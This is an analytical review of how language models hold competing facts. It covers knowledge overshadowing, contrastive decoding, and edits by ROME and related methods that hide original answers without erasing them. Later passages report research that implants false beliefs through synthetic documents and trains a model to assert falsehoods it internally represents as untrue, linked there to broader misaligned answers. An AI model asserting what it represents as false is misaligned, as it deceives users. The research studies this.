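R = (share of rare questions answered with A) / (share of common questions answered with A)

If the model ignored the words that distinguish the two groups, it would answer A equally often in both, and R would be 1. If it never answered A to a rare question, R would be 0. Dividing by the share of common questions answered with A accounts for models that haven't fully learned the common answer.

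R doesn't show whether the model also stored the rare answer, B. R would be high if A displaced B, or if the model never learned B and fell back on A.

In 2024, Zhang and colleagues first looked for overshadowing in OLMo 7B, whose training corpus is public. When asked for outstanding female AI scientists, the model included two men, Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio. The researchers counted 431 mentions of male AI scientists in the corpus and none of female ones. The search therefore found no rare fact to displace, yet the model also named Fei-Fei Li, who is a woman. The published table has only five examples, so it illustrates the effect but doesn't show how common it is.

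The stronger evidence comes from fine-tuning, where the researchers controlled how many examples of each kind the model saw. In one example of the location task, the answer is Dubai for five events and Istanbul for a sixth. All six questions start with the same words, so a model can get most of them right by learning to answer "Dubai" whatever the event. The researchers used the same approach for dates, gender and questions containing "not". In every task, raising the ratio of common to rare examples from 10:1 to 100:1 made the model more likely to give the common answer to the rare question.

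Because the researchers set the ratio themselves, this is causal evidence. But adding examples with the answer Dubai makes the word more common and also pairs it more often with the wording of the question, so the evidence doesn't separate the effects of these two kinds of frequency.

### The log-linear law

In 2025, Zhang and colleagues proposed that R increases by a fixed amount each time the ratio is multiplied by a fixed number:

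R = α × log(P / P₀)

Here P is the number of common examples divided by the number of rare ones, α sets how steeply R rises, and P₀ is the ratio at which R would be zero. They proposed the same form, with different constants, for two other quantities. One is the size of the model. The other is relative length, defined as

L = (tokens in the shared words + tokens in the distinguishing words) / (tokens in the distinguishing words)

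In the North Korean example, "singer" is one token and the shared words are six tokens, so L is 7. The law predicts more errors when a short detail appears in a long question. To illustrate this, the researchers asked GPT-4o about a dead cat put into Schrödinger's box. GPT-4o gave the cat a 0% chance of being alive when the question was short, but 50% when a longer description surrounded the word "dead". This is a single example, and the added description may have changed more than the length.

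To test the law, the researchers trained models on sequences of random tokens, which a model could not already know. They varied one quantity at a time, using ratios and relative lengths of up to 100:1 and models with 160 million to 13 billion parameters. They describe this as training from scratch, although their appendix mentions fine-tuning Llama 2 on the same data. They then used the fitted lines to predict R for models fine-tuned on ordinary language. The average error was 8.0% of the actual value, or about 5 percentage points when R is 60%.

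The 2024 results allow a worked example. For questions about where an event took place, R in Llama 2 7B was 51.2% at a ratio of 10:1 and 74.4% at 100:1. A line through these two points rises by 23.2 percentage points for every tenfold increase in the ratio, which gives

R = 23.2 × log10(P / 0.062)

At 50:1 this gives 67.4%, close to the 67.8% the researchers measured. Doubling the ratio adds about 7 percentage points, whether from 10:1 to 20:1 or from 50:1 to 100:1. The table repeats the calculation for two other models, again using a line through the first and last measurements.

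| Ratio | Llama 2 7B, locations: measured / line | GPT-J 6B, locations: measured / line | Pythia 1B, random tokens: measured / line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:1 | 51.2% / 51.2% | 28.8% / 28.8% | 38.9% / 38.9% |
| 25:1 | 59.4% / 60.4% | 40.2% / 47.6% | 80.3% / 63.0% |
| 50:1 | 67.8% / 67.4% | 52.4% / 61.8% | 94.7% / 81.3% |
| 100:1 | 74.4% / 74.4% | 76.0% / 76.0% | 99.5% / 99.5% |

The line fits Llama well but misses by up to 9 points for GPT-J and 17 for Pythia. In GPT-J the rate rises faster at high ratios, while in Pythia it flattens as it approaches 100%. Even for Llama, the law can't hold at every ratio. The line passes 100% at about 1,270:1, and it gives an R of 28% when the two kinds of example are equally common, although neither could then overshadow the other by frequency. The law is better read as a summary of the ratios tested than as a prediction for a web-scale corpus.

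The evidence on model size is weaker. In the 2024 experiments with random tokens, R at a ratio of 10:1 was 46.6% for the smallest Pythia model and 63.4% for the largest. At 100:1, R was higher for the smallest model (95.8%) than for the largest (92.7%). In the test of ambiguous names, larger models generally did better, from 77.6% for Gemma to 91.9% for GPT-4o. These results may be compatible, because large commercial models have probably also seen more text about the less common meanings, whereas Zhang and colleagues gave every model the same few rare examples.

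Zhang and colleagues attribute overshadowing to overgeneralisation, in which the model learns the common pattern and applies it to cases where it doesn't hold. As evidence, they reported in 2024 that stronger weight decay, which often improves generalisation, also raised the error rate. They also derived an upper limit on a model's error on the common examples. One part of this limit shrinks in proportion to 1/√m, where m is the number of those examples. But a limit on errors about the common fact doesn't determine how often a model will wrongly apply that fact to the rare case. The derivation is therefore consistent with the trend but doesn't explain why the trend is logarithmic.

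Factors other than the ratio may also matter during training. *Pierce the Mists, Greet the Sky* (2025) considers the total size of the training set and the rare facts' share of the training loss.

### Recovering the rare answer

If a common association drowns out one word of the question, comparing the model's output with and without that word might bring the rare answer forward. Zhang and colleagues built a decoding method on this idea, called CoDA (Contrastive Decoding to Amplify Overshadowed Knowledge), which leaves the weights unchanged. It works like this:

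1. Run the model on the full prompt and record the probability of each possible next token.
2. Mask one token of the prompt, run the model again, and compare the two sets of probabilities. Repeat with other tokens until a combined score indicates that the masked one was overshadowed.
3. Among tokens with at least 1% of the top token's probability, choose the one with the highest value of

score = ln P(token, full prompt) − ln P(token, masked prompt)

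For tokens that are plausible only with the full prompt, the method subtracts a common baseline instead.

Suppose a prompt asks for a famous African researcher in machine learning. The model gives Yoshua Bengio, who is Canadian, a probability of 0.50, and a suitable African researcher 0.10. Masking "African" changes these to 0.60 and 0.02. (All four numbers are invented.) Bengio's score is ln(0.50 / 0.60), or −0.18, and the other researcher's is ln(0.10 / 0.02), or 1.61. CoDA therefore chooses the African researcher, although greedy decoding would have chosen Bengio.

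The table shows the percentage of answers that exactly matched the right one.

| Task | Llama 2 7B chat, greedy | Llama 2 7B chat, CoDA | Mistral 7B, greedy | Mistral 7B, CoDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overshadowed random sequences | 20.8% | 46.8% | 21.6% | 49.5% |
| Overshadowed dates | 41.4% | 65.0% | 39.5% | 61.2% |
| Passages with a replaced name | 8.5% | 26.8% | 12.6% | 27.7% |
| Proverbs with an unusual ending | 28.8% | 41.9% | 31.3% | 42.5% |

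The first two rows help show whether the models had learned the rare answers. CoDA supplies no new facts, so when it recovers the right random sequence, the weights must have contained some association between that sequence and the distinguishing words. But it didn't recover the answer in more than half of the cases, and the model may never have learned those answers. In the last two rows, the prompt supplies the right answer, so those gains concern conflicts between the prompt and memory.

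Finding the overshadowed word is the harder part. The researchers' test for whether a prompt would cause this kind of error was right in only 18% to 53% of cases, depending on the model and task. Asking the model directly did much worse. CoDA also needs extra runs of the model, and it lowered Llama's scores on two of five general benchmarks, by 1.5 and 1.8 points.

### Fame and specific associations

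If entity frequency caused these errors, a model choosing between two people should wrongly pick the more famous one more often. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Hu, Tong and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 2,925 questions about pairs of similar scientists. Each question describes a scientist in terms that broadly fit both, then adds a fact that rules one out. For example, saying that a physicist did not formulate special relativity rules out Albert Einstein and leaves Enrico Fermi.

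The researchers tested commercial models including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and error rates ranged from 2.5% to 37.2%. They also asked separately about the deciding fact for each scientist. On its low thinking setting, Claude gave the correct fact for both scientists in 76.3% of the pairs, but still chose the wrong scientist in 19.0% of those pairs. When the researchers put both scientists' profiles in the prompt, six of the eight model settings made no errors. The models could compare the two scientists when the prompt included the facts, but didn't always use the same facts from memory.

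Hu and colleagues estimated each scientist's fame from the views, length and external links of their Wikipedia page. Contrary to expectation, Claude's error rate was lower when the wrong scientist was the more famous one (17.4%) than otherwise (34.2%), and the direction was the same for every model setting. This is correlational, and models may know more about famous scientists, which would make them easier to rule out. But it counts against a general preference for famous names. The researchers suggest that the errors come from specific associations, such as between a scientist and an award, though they had no training data in which to count these associations.

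Tong, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *When the Wrong Key Wins*, followed this up with a model of the choice between two answers. In their account, each answer depends on a learned association, which they call a key, and the words of the question make some keys more active than others. Under simplifying assumptions, they derive

P(right) / P(wrong) ∝ P(right key and question words) / P(wrong key and question words)

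where the probabilities on the right describe how often things occurred together in the training data. The formula assumes that the model has learned both facts and inherits these statistics, so it needs separate evidence.

The researchers first tested the cues in the question. On questions about scientists for which Llama 3.1 8B knew the relevant facts, they replaced the internal vectors for a phrase, such as the name of an award, with an average vector. This changed the margin between the two scientists far more than replacing the vectors for an unrelated phrase of equal length. The effect was about as large when the model had answered correctly as when it had not, so a strong association doesn't by itself lead to an error.

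Among questions that the model got wrong, 19.3% of pairs of cues pushed strongly in opposite directions, compared with 13.7% among those it got right. Tong and colleagues then took 91 wrong answers with such a pair and sampled ten new replies to each question under several conditions.

| Cue neutralised | Right scientist named | Wrong scientist named |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37.9% | 60.9% |
| The one favouring the wrong scientist | 52.4% | 44.7% |
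| The one favouring the right scientist | 15.4% | 83.5% |
| Both | 25.9% | 70.5% |

Even without any change, the model named the right scientist in more than a third of the samples. So the model could give either answer, and the cues affected which one it gave. This is causal evidence that the words in a question influence the answer, but it doesn't show that their influence comes from training frequency.

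### Changing only the pairings

Tong and colleagues used further training on invented facts. They made up 50 pairs of people and wrote 40 sentences about each person. Some of these sentences linked both people in a pair to the same two invented institutions. In the condition with the fewest such sentences, each person appeared with each institution in 2 of the 40. In the condition with the most, one person appeared with the first institution in 28 sentences and with the second in 2, while the other person had the reverse. The remaining sentences stated a neutral fact.

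Each person therefore always had 40 sentences, the two institutions always appeared equally often, and only the pairings differed. This separates pairing frequency from entity frequency, which the Dubai experiment and the Wikipedia comparisons could not do.

The test prompts contained biographies of both people and asked which of them matched a description. The description mentioned one of the institutions, but both biographies listed it, so it gave no reason to choose either person. The researchers measured how much the model favored the wrong person over the right one, averaged over the tokens in their names. They took this margin when the prompt mentioned the wrong person's usual institution and subtracted the margin when it mentioned the right person's. A positive difference means that the pairings in training influenced the choice.

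The table gives averages over three training runs. The slope is how much the difference increases between the lowest dose and the highest, according to a straight line fitted to all five doses.

| Model | Lowest dose | Highest dose | Average slope | Slopes of the three runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.028 | 0.232 | 0.221 | 0.338, 0.159, 0.165 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.002 | 0.064 | 0.054 | 0.042, 0.099, 0.020 |
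| Ministral 3 3B | 0.013 | 0.564 | 0.531 | 0.616, 0.359, 0.618 |

All nine slopes are positive, which supports the claim that pairing frequency affects later choices, but the size of the effect varies greatly. In Ministral, at the highest dose, mentioning the wrong person's usual institution instead of the right person's multiplied the odds in favour of the wrong person by about 1.8 (exp(0.564)) per token of the name. In Llama, it multiplied them by about 1.07, which would change the answer only if the margin was already close to zero.

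The researchers trained only the last four layers of existing models for two passes through the sentences, and they acknowledge that this doesn't reconstruct the original training. Facts that a model learns over a full training run might compete more or less strongly than these did. All three models were trained on the same kind of sentences in the same proportions, yet Ministral's average slope was about ten times Llama's. So an exact count of the pairings in a corpus wouldn't be enough to predict how strongly a particular model favours the common one.

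## The original fact after a model has been edited

In the earlier cases, the rival answers came from text, either in training or in the prompt. Knowledge editing creates a rival answer by changing the weights directly, usually to update a fact without retraining the whole model. Developers then check whether the edited model gives the new answer. Even if the model passes, the old answer may still be in the weights with a lower logit.

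### How ROME changes one fact

The best-known editing method is ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), which Meng, Bau and colleagues introduced in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022). This locate-then-edit method first looks for the place where the model recalls facts, then changes the weights there. To find this place in GPT-2 XL, the researchers added noise to the subject of each sentence and then restored one internal state at a time. Restoring the outputs of middle-layer MLPs at the last token of the subject's name did much to bring back the right answer.

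Each MLP ends in a matrix of weights, W, which turns an incoming vector k (the key) into an output Wk (the value). To move the Space Needle from Seattle to Paris, ROME does the following:

1. Run the model on short random texts that end in "Space Needle", and average the keys at the last token of the name. Call the result k*.
2. Search for an output v* that makes the model name Paris as the Space Needle's city, while barely changing how it completes "Space Needle is a".
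3. Change W so that k* produces v*, with as little effect as possible on other keys.

After the change, the output for any key k is

W(new)k = Wk + s(k) × (v* − Wk*)

s(k) = (C⁻¹k*)ᵀk / (C⁻¹k*)ᵀk*

where C summarises the keys that the model produces on a sample of Wikipedia text. The number s(k) measures how closely a key matches the Space Needle's. For k* itself it is 1, so the old output cancels out and only v* remains. For an unrelated subject it should be close to 0.

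At this layer, the edit fully replaces the old output for k*. But it doesn't change any other layer, and Hochman and colleagues found that most facts can be recalled through more than one set of layers. The words before the subject also affect its key. If they lower s(k), the edit adds less, and the old weights may again make Seattle the more likely answer.

### Edits that contradict each other

ROME attaches a new fact to the subject's name, so the model's answer can depend on which name a question starts from. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2023) showed this in *Unveiling the Pitfalls of Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models*, using GPT-2 XL and GPT-J. In their example, one edit changes Marie's husband from Pierre to Jacques, and a second changes Jacques's wife from Marie to Maurice. After both edits, the model should no longer treat Jacques as Marie's husband.

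With ROME, the second edit changed the probability of the older fact by less than 1% on average. On the "implicit" measure, the newer fact never became more probable than the older one. But when both edits had the same subject and relation, the newer answer became the more probable one more than 99% of the time. The model can therefore hold two contradictory answers, one attached to Marie and the other to Jacques. Editing may not be the only cause, because models that learn "A is B" often fail to learn "B is A".

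The same study also edited facts away and then back again. For questions with several correct answers, doing this with ROME left 67% to 79% of the other correct answers less probable than before the first edit, so the second edit did not return the model to its original state.

### Prompts that bring the old answer back

An edited model may also return to its old answer when the prompt changes. Xie, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing*, edited Llama 3 8B so that it named Donald Trump as the US president instead of Joe Biden. When they put "Is Joe Biden the President of the U.S.?" before the test sentence, the model named Biden again.

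The researchers tried three kinds of added text: a question like this one, a repetition of the old answer, and a Wikipedia summary about that answer. ROME had succeeded on every edit under the ordinary test, but the old answer returned in 38% to 62% of cases, depending on the added text. For AlphaEdit, a newer method designed to protect unrelated knowledge, the range was 35% to 73%. These rates don't apply to edits in general, because the researchers included only cases that met their definition of a superficial edit.

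The added text also names the old answer, so the model might be copying "Biden" instead of recalling it. Xie and colleagues found that the added text weakened the new answer at the subject's name in the earlier layers, as a poorer match with ROME's key would, but the old answer did not overtake it there. Attention heads in later layers then added the old answer at the final position, which fits either copying or recall. Adding text that names some third person could help to distinguish copying from recall.

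### One mask for many edits

Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *One Mask to Rule Them All* by leaving the prompt unchanged and setting some of the edited weights to zero. They looked for one fixed set of positions in the edited matrix, called a mask, that would reverse many different edits when zeroed.

They trained the mask on 3,000 separate ROME edits covering ten relations. For each edit, they loaded the edited matrix and applied the same mask. Training adjusted only the choice of positions, to make the original answer more probable than the new one, remove few weights, and keep the model's output close to the unedited model's. They then tested the mask on 1,700 other edits. They also trained masks for MEMIT, a related method that can edit thousands of facts at once across several layers, and tested them on 1,000 new edits.

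The table shows results on edits the masks were not trained on. The last column gives how often the model's top token matched the unedited model's.

| Method | Model | Weights set to zero in the masked layer | Original answer ahead of the new one | Same top token as the unedited model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | GPT-2 XL | 10.0% | 82% | 77% |
| ROME | Llama 3.2 3B | 10.0% | 79% | 72% |
| ROME | Qwen2.5 7B | 15.3% | 68% | 66% |
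| MEMIT | GPT-2 XL | 4.5% | 74% | 78% |
| MEMIT | Llama 3.2 3B | 8.8% | 78% | 65% |
| MEMIT | Qwen2.5 7B | 7.9% | 70% | 60% |

Without a mask, the original answer was ahead of the edited one in 7.2% of cases for MEMIT on GPT-2 XL and in less than 2% for the other combinations. As with the capitals that JuICE recovered, the mask could not have supplied the original answers, so they must come from the remaining weights.

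The researchers ran several controls:

- On ten relations absent from training, the ROME mask put the original answer ahead in 77% of cases for GPT-2 XL and 59% for Llama. A model with no preference between the two answers would score about 50%, so the Llama result is weak.
- The mask did not wreck the models' general ability to predict text. In GPT-2 XL, ROME had raised perplexity, a measure of prediction error, from 17.8 to 44.5, and the mask lowered it to 25.7.
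- Simply zeroing the weights that the edit had changed most could reverse over 90% of edits, but only by removing about 30% of the layer.

Another weakness of the Llama results is that the unedited model gave the original answers an average probability of only about 0.000025, compared with 0.045 in GPT-2 XL. At that level, the original answer could rarely have been Llama's top token, so when the top token matches the unedited model's, the model has usually returned to a word other than the original answer.

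### Whether edits work through attention

Holmov and colleagues conclude that edits suppress the original fact without erasing it. In their account, the edited layer adds an unusually strong signal at the subject's name. Later attention layers then give too much weight to that signal, an effect the researchers call overattention, and the original fact no longer reaches the output.

They support this by splitting the answers' logits into contributions from each layer. In GPT-2 XL, the edited MLP contributed about 35 times as much to the new answer as it normally contributed to the original one. Contributions from later attention layers then rose sharply, while those from later MLPs stayed roughly the same as usual. The mask removed most of the increase in the attention layers' contributions.

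This measurement shows how much attention layers add to a logit, which isn't enough to establish "overattention". A head can add more without attending more to the subject if the signal there is stronger. In Geva and colleagues' account, attention heads normally extract the answer from the subject's vector, so even an edit that completely erased Seattle would have to work through them. The jump is therefore consistent with either suppression or replacement.

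The researchers also ran ROME with the mask already in place, and its success rate fell from 98% to 38%. They conclude that edits need the masked weights. But those weights are in the matrix that ROME rewrites, so masking any part of it would probably lower the success rate somewhat. Repeating the test with a random mask of the same size would show how large a drop to expect from masking alone.

In GPT-2 XL, the edit's changes were about a tenth as large at the masked positions as across the whole matrix, so the mask mostly disables weights that the edit barely altered, rather than just undoing the edit. It may be blocking a route through the network that the new answer depends on. *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (2025) suggests why such a route might exist. It argues that a method optimized to change an output as efficiently as possible can exploit hidden shortcuts in the network, as adversarial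 attacks do, without changing the meaning the model attaches to the subject.

### Surviving facts and reconstructed ones

When a mask brings back "Seattle", the original association may have survived the edit, or the model may have inferred the answer from related facts that the edit didn't change, such as the Space Needle's location in Washington State. Some CounterFact questions are even easier to answer without the original association. For example, a model could guess from Danielle Darrieux's name alone that her mother tongue is French.

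Holmov and colleagues' results do not distinguish between these possibilities, because both would put the original answer ahead. An experiment with arbitrary facts could distinguish between them. Pham and colleagues invented people who attended universities with names like Ukopnwm, which can't be inferred from anything else about the person. If a researcher edited that fact and a mask trained on other edits restored "Ukopnwm", the original association must have survived the edit.

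For real facts, a researcher could train a second model on the same data, minus any statement of the Space Needle's location. If that model also preferred Seattle to Paris, the edited model's recovery of Seattle would be poor evidence that the original fact had survived the edit. The researcher could also remove the related facts from the edited model and see whether the mask still works. For someone who needs a fact to be unrecoverable, the edit has failed whether the fact survived or the model inferred it from related facts. The difference matters for deciding whether the model still stores two answers, or stores one and can infer the other.

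### What replaces a lost edit

If an edit only suppresses the original answer, damaging the edit might bring that answer back. *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?* (Cheng, Youssef and colleagues, 2026) tested how ordinary fine-tuning affects edits across 254 combinations of models, editing methods and training settings. The fine-tuning data consisted of commonsense or multi-step questions unrelated to the edits.

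Edits generally became less reliable after fine-tuning, but the size of the loss varied widely. In Llama 2, 93.2% of 1,000 AlphaEdit edits worked at first, but only 50.5% still worked after fine-tuning with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights. In GPT-J, the success rate of 1,000 MEMIT edits fell from 99.1% to 98.7% after full fine-tuning.

Cheng and colleagues examined examples by hand and report that when fine-tuning erased an edit, the model often produced a more frequent word of the same kind instead of its original answer. For example, the unedited model placed Laurent Cars's employment in Paris, and the edit changed this to Philadelphia. After fine-tuning, the model's answer was London.

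They give no count of how often this happens. Of the three lost edits they list, one answer changed to London, one repeated the subject of the question, and one returned to the original. The last edit was about where the television programme "Savdhaan India" was created, so the model could have copied "India" from the title.

Even the reply "London" doesn't show that the model had lost Paris. On this dataset, the researchers counted an edit as successful if the new answer was more probable than the original. If they applied the same rule to this example, Paris had again become more probable than Philadelphia, and London was more probable than both. That would count as a recovery under Holmov and colleagues' main measure. Fine-tuning may also have weakened the original fact. They could check this by asking the same question of a model that had been fine-tuned but never edited.

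Fine-tuning only the unedited layers also removed some edits. In Llama 2 with 100 AlphaEdit edits, it reduced the edits' success rate from 96% to 72%. The rate fell to 66% after fine-tuning only the edited layers, but was 98% after fine-tuning all layers. An edit's success therefore depends on the layers it left unchanged as well as the ones it changed.

### Facts implanted through documents

Synthetic document fine-tuning implants a fact more gradually, by training a model on many invented documents that take the fact for granted. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) compared this method with AlphaEdit and with prompts written to be as convincing as possible, mostly in Llama 3.3 70B. For each false fact, the researchers trained the model on 40,000 invented documents mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages. One false fact was that cakes bake best at 450°F, rather than the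 usual 350°F.

Models trained on documents used the false temperature in related tasks, such as writing code for a smart oven. For most facts, they kept to the false version when told that they had been trained on something false, and through four rounds of debate with another model. Facts inserted with AlphaEdit seldom carried over to other tasks. The comparison is somewhat unfair to AlphaEdit because it makes single-sentence changes, so the researchers had to break each detailed story into separate edits.

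An edited model could still mention the original answer. A Qwen3-32B model trained on the cake documents noted in its reasoning that 350°F was common advice, then settled on 450°F. Trained-in claims were easier to dislodge when they contradicted basic science. A model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. As with Marie and Jacques, the answer depended on how the question was asked.

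Slocum and colleagues also trained probes on ordinary true and false statements. After document training, the probes usually classified the implanted fact as true and the original as false. But they did the same for facts supplied in a prompt, which the models often abandoned under pressure, so this result alone is weak evidence that a fact has been replaced. In a stricter test on Llama 3.1 8B, the researchers trained probes specifically to tell implanted falsehoods from true statements. These probes caught most of the falsehoods, but missed three of the five about events before the model's training cutoff and all of those about later events, which had no original answer to replace.

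Sutradhar and Roger tried a different internal test, using a refined version of the logit lens to count words such as "false" and "wrong" in the middle layers. A model trained on documents about one false fact showed few such words when it stated that fact, but many when it processed a different false fact. This suggests that the model no longer marked the implanted claim as false, though it doesn't show whether the true answer was still stored. The training also made models worse at telling real places and things from invented ones.

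How the training texts present a false fact also affects how much of the original remains. In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) tested this by training Qwen3.6-27B on false versions of 12 facts, one at a time. They generated one set of training answers by telling a model to assert the false version and never admit that it was false. They generated the other set by giving a model a description of a world in which the false version was true, along with its consequences. They removed these prompts before training, so the trained model saw only the answers.

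Both kinds of training made the model state the false fact. To measure what remained of the true one, the researchers used a truth probe:

surviving belief = (average score of true statements − average score of false statements) / spread of scores on unrelated prompts

A positive value means the probe still rates the original fact as more true. Most models fell below zero with the coherent story. With the instructed assertions, the values were higher, even though the models' stated answers were just as false.

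Among models trained on instructed assertions, those with more surviving belief also gave more harmful or otherwise misaligned answers to questions unrelated to the implanted fact, with a correlation of 0.96 on one set of questions and 0.77 on another. For 11 of the 12 facts, models trained on the coherent story gave fewer such answers. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues attribute these answers to the mismatch between what a model asserts and what it still represents as true. But the two sets of training answers also differed in wording, and models with the same surviving belief behaved differently depending on which set they were trained on.

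## Correct answers that can be read inside the model but are not given

Villegas-Suarez and colleagues used a probe to look for true facts in models that they had trained to state false ones. Models without this training can also give a wrong answer while their internal states favour the right one. The wrong answer may be only a plausible guess rather than a competing fact from the training texts, so researchers first have to show that the right answer was available to the model.

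One simple way to find these answers is to look at the tokens that scored just below the model's top choice. Tao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLMs Really Not Knowledgeable?*, measured how often the right answer was among a model's highest-scoring tokens. In their example, a model names Seattle as the capital of Washington state but also gives a high score to the right answer, Olympia. On questions from DBpedia, a database of general facts, the right answer was Llama 3 8B's highest-scoring token 17.2% of the time and among its top five 57.9% of the time.

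These figures probably overstate what the model has stored. Because many tokens are only parts of words, the researchers counted a token as a match if it shared three consecutive characters with the right answer, so "Madison" would match Jackson. The same model's ordinary accuracy was below 10% on every part of the dataset, so the loose matching may inflate even the score at k = 1. A high score for Olympia may also mean only that the model links the city to Washington state.

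A second experiment is more convincing because the model had to output the answer. The prompts allowed the reply "unsure", but Tao and colleagues blocked its tokens. On the best-known tenth of DBpedia's subjects, accuracy rose from 11.2% to 23.0% for Llama 3 70B and from 9.8% to 13.6% for Llama 3 8B, but some of the extra correct answers may have been lucky guesses.

### Ranking right answers above wrong ones

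Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, start from a definition of knowledge that doesn't depend on a single reply. They take a list of right and wrong answers to a question, score each one, and calculate

K = (right–wrong pairs in which the right answer scores higher) / (all right–wrong pairs)

By this definition, a model has full knowledge of the fact if K is 1. External scores use only the model's output probabilities, while internal scores can also use its intermediate states. A model has hidden knowledge if an internal score gives a higher average K than any external score.

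The researchers compared three external scores with one internal score. The external scores were the probability that the model would write the answer, the same probability adjusted for length, and the probability that the model would call the answer correct when asked to check it. The internal score came from a linear probe, which read the model's state after the model processed the question and a candidate answer.

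One study tested instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B on about 1,700 questions about spouses, authors, manufacturers and record labels. For each question, the researchers sampled 1,000 answers at temperature 1 and added the right answer if it had not appeared. Another language model marked each answer right or wrong.

One question was which company produces the Volvo B58. The Volvo B58 is a bus made by Volvo Buses, but B58 is also the name of a BMW engine. The table shows how Gemma scored six answers.

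| Answer | Marked as | Probability of writing it | Probe's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | Right | about 0 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | Right | 0.012 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | Wrong | 0.001 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | Wrong | about 0 | 0.028 |
| BMW | Wrong | 0.761 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | Wrong | about 0 | 0.002 |

Two right answers and four wrong ones make eight pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The probabilities of writing each answer put three of these pairs in the right order, so K is 0.375. Asking Gemma to check each answer orders five pairs correctly, and the probe orders all eight correctly. But ranking answers to the same question is easier than judging each one separately. The probe scored even its top-ranked answer below 0.5, so it would have rejected all six if each had been judged on its own.

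The probe gave a higher average K than every external score for all four kinds of question in all three models. The relative gap averaged 40%, ranging from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. Asking the model to check an answer was always the best external method, and it accounts for Llama's small gap. So a model can often recognise a right answer that it is unlikely to write. The definition covers every possible external score, but the researchers tried only three, with one wording of each question, so a better checking prompt might reveal still more.

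For 56% of the questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. Yet for 9% of all questions, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong one even though the model never produced it in those samples. Under stricter conditions, which also required the right answer's probability to be below 1%, the figure was 7.2%.

Some of these answers might appear if the model were sampled more times, while others may be far less likely to. Calling them stored answers stretches the term, because the evidence here shows that the model can rank them but not that it can produce them.

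The probe is also far from reliable at detecting right answers. At least one of the 1,000 samples was right for 44.3% of questions, but choosing the sample that the probe ranked highest gave an accuracy of only 23.7%, compared with 21.2% for greedy decoding. When the samples included a right answer, the probe still ranked a wrong one highest nearly half the time. When the researchers made sure that the right answer was always included, accuracy rose to 32.0%.

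### Choosing from a list of options

A model can get a multiple-choice question wrong even though it only has to recognise the right answer among the options. Park, Pyun and Jo (2026), in *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions*, note that a model may answer an open question correctly and then pick a wrong option when the same question comes with choices. Earlier studies attributed such errors to preferences for particular options, superficial cues and the style of the answers. A wrong choice on such a test is therefore poor evidence that the model lacks the fact or has stored a conflicting one.

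The three researchers trained two linear probes on the model's internal states, one to predict the right option and the other to predict the option the model would pick. The table gives the model's own accuracy and how many percentage points the first probe added.

| Benchmark | Qwen2.5 7B: accuracy / gain | Llama 3.1 8B: accuracy / gain |
|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA (common falsehoods) | 58.8% / +21.3 | 56.7% / +19.6 |
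| BBQ (social bias, questions about age) | 83.2% / +9.3 | 59.9% / +29.3 |
| GSM8K (arithmetic) | 47.8% / +2.5 | 32.6% / +4.1 |
| MMLU (science and mathematics) | 65.2% / +0.2 | 54.7% / +0.2 |
| ARC-Challenge (science) | 90.9% / 0.0 | 85.0% / +0.2 |

On the two science tests, reading the internal state was no better than reading the answer. Gekhman and colleagues found a large gap between the two for open questions about obscure facts, which almost disappears here. They used different questions and models, but the contrast fits their finding that models recognise more answers than they write.

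The large gains on BBQ could also have arisen because the probes learned from their training labels that "undetermined" is often the right answer on this test. It is correct for about half of the questions, where the text doesn't give enough information to choose a person. Llama picked it in only 13% to 27% of cases, while the probes picked it in 38% to 51%. The researchers instead suggest that a preference for definite answers leads models to override what they have encoded.

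### Whether the probe supplies the answer

The same objection applies to any trained probe, and Gekhman and colleagues took several precautions against it. They trained their probe on separate questions and, for questions about marriages, made sure that nobody who was the subject of a training question was the answer to a test question. Knowing who is married to whom in the training questions doesn't help identify other couples, so a linear probe could hardly have worked out the test answers by itself.

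They also trained the probe mainly to separate a right answer from a wrong one for the same question, using questions that the model had answered correctly. Otherwise the probe might learn only to detect when the model is unsure, which wouldn't help it rank the answers to one question. The right answers in this training set were the model's top choices, and the wrong ones were sampled at a high temperature. The probe could therefore have learned to favour probable answers, but that would lower its score for an answer that never appeared in 1,000 samples.

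The probe could still be using other shortcuts. The same record label can be the right answer to many questions, so the probe could have learned that some labels are right more often than others. "Volvo Buses" shares a word with its question, and a probe could learn that such answers are often right when the question asks for a manufacturer.

Ruscio and Thompson (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, tested the objection with several methods of reading the same states. They asked eight models of 1 to 8 billion parameters 500 questions each from PopQA, a set of questions about entities of varying popularity. They counted a failure when the first token of the right answer was not the highest-scoring token containing a letter or digit. Each model failed on between 358 and 426 questions.

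They then checked whether the right token outscored up to eight decoys in the middle layers. The decoys were answers to other questions of the same kind, so a city was compared only with other cities. The table shows the number of failures in which the right token outscored the decoys.

| Method of reading the middle layers | Failures in which the right token beat every decoy |
|---|---|
| Logit lens | 23% to 42% |
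| Tuned lens (the logit lens with a fitted correction for each layer) | 33% to 43% |
| Trained probe | 27% to 31% |
| Same probe, trained on random labels | 10% to 15% |

Ranking nine candidates at random would put the right one first 11% of the time, and the probe with random labels did about that well. The trained probe beat the random-label probe by 14 to 21 percentage points. Some of the trained probe's successes are luck, so its 27% to 31% success rate does not mean that the models had the answer in that share of failures.

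The logit lens is useful here because it isn't trained on correct answers, so it can't have learned any. It still scored above the 11% in every model. But the three methods often disagreed about which answers were readable, and all three picked out the same answer in only 10% to 16% of failures.

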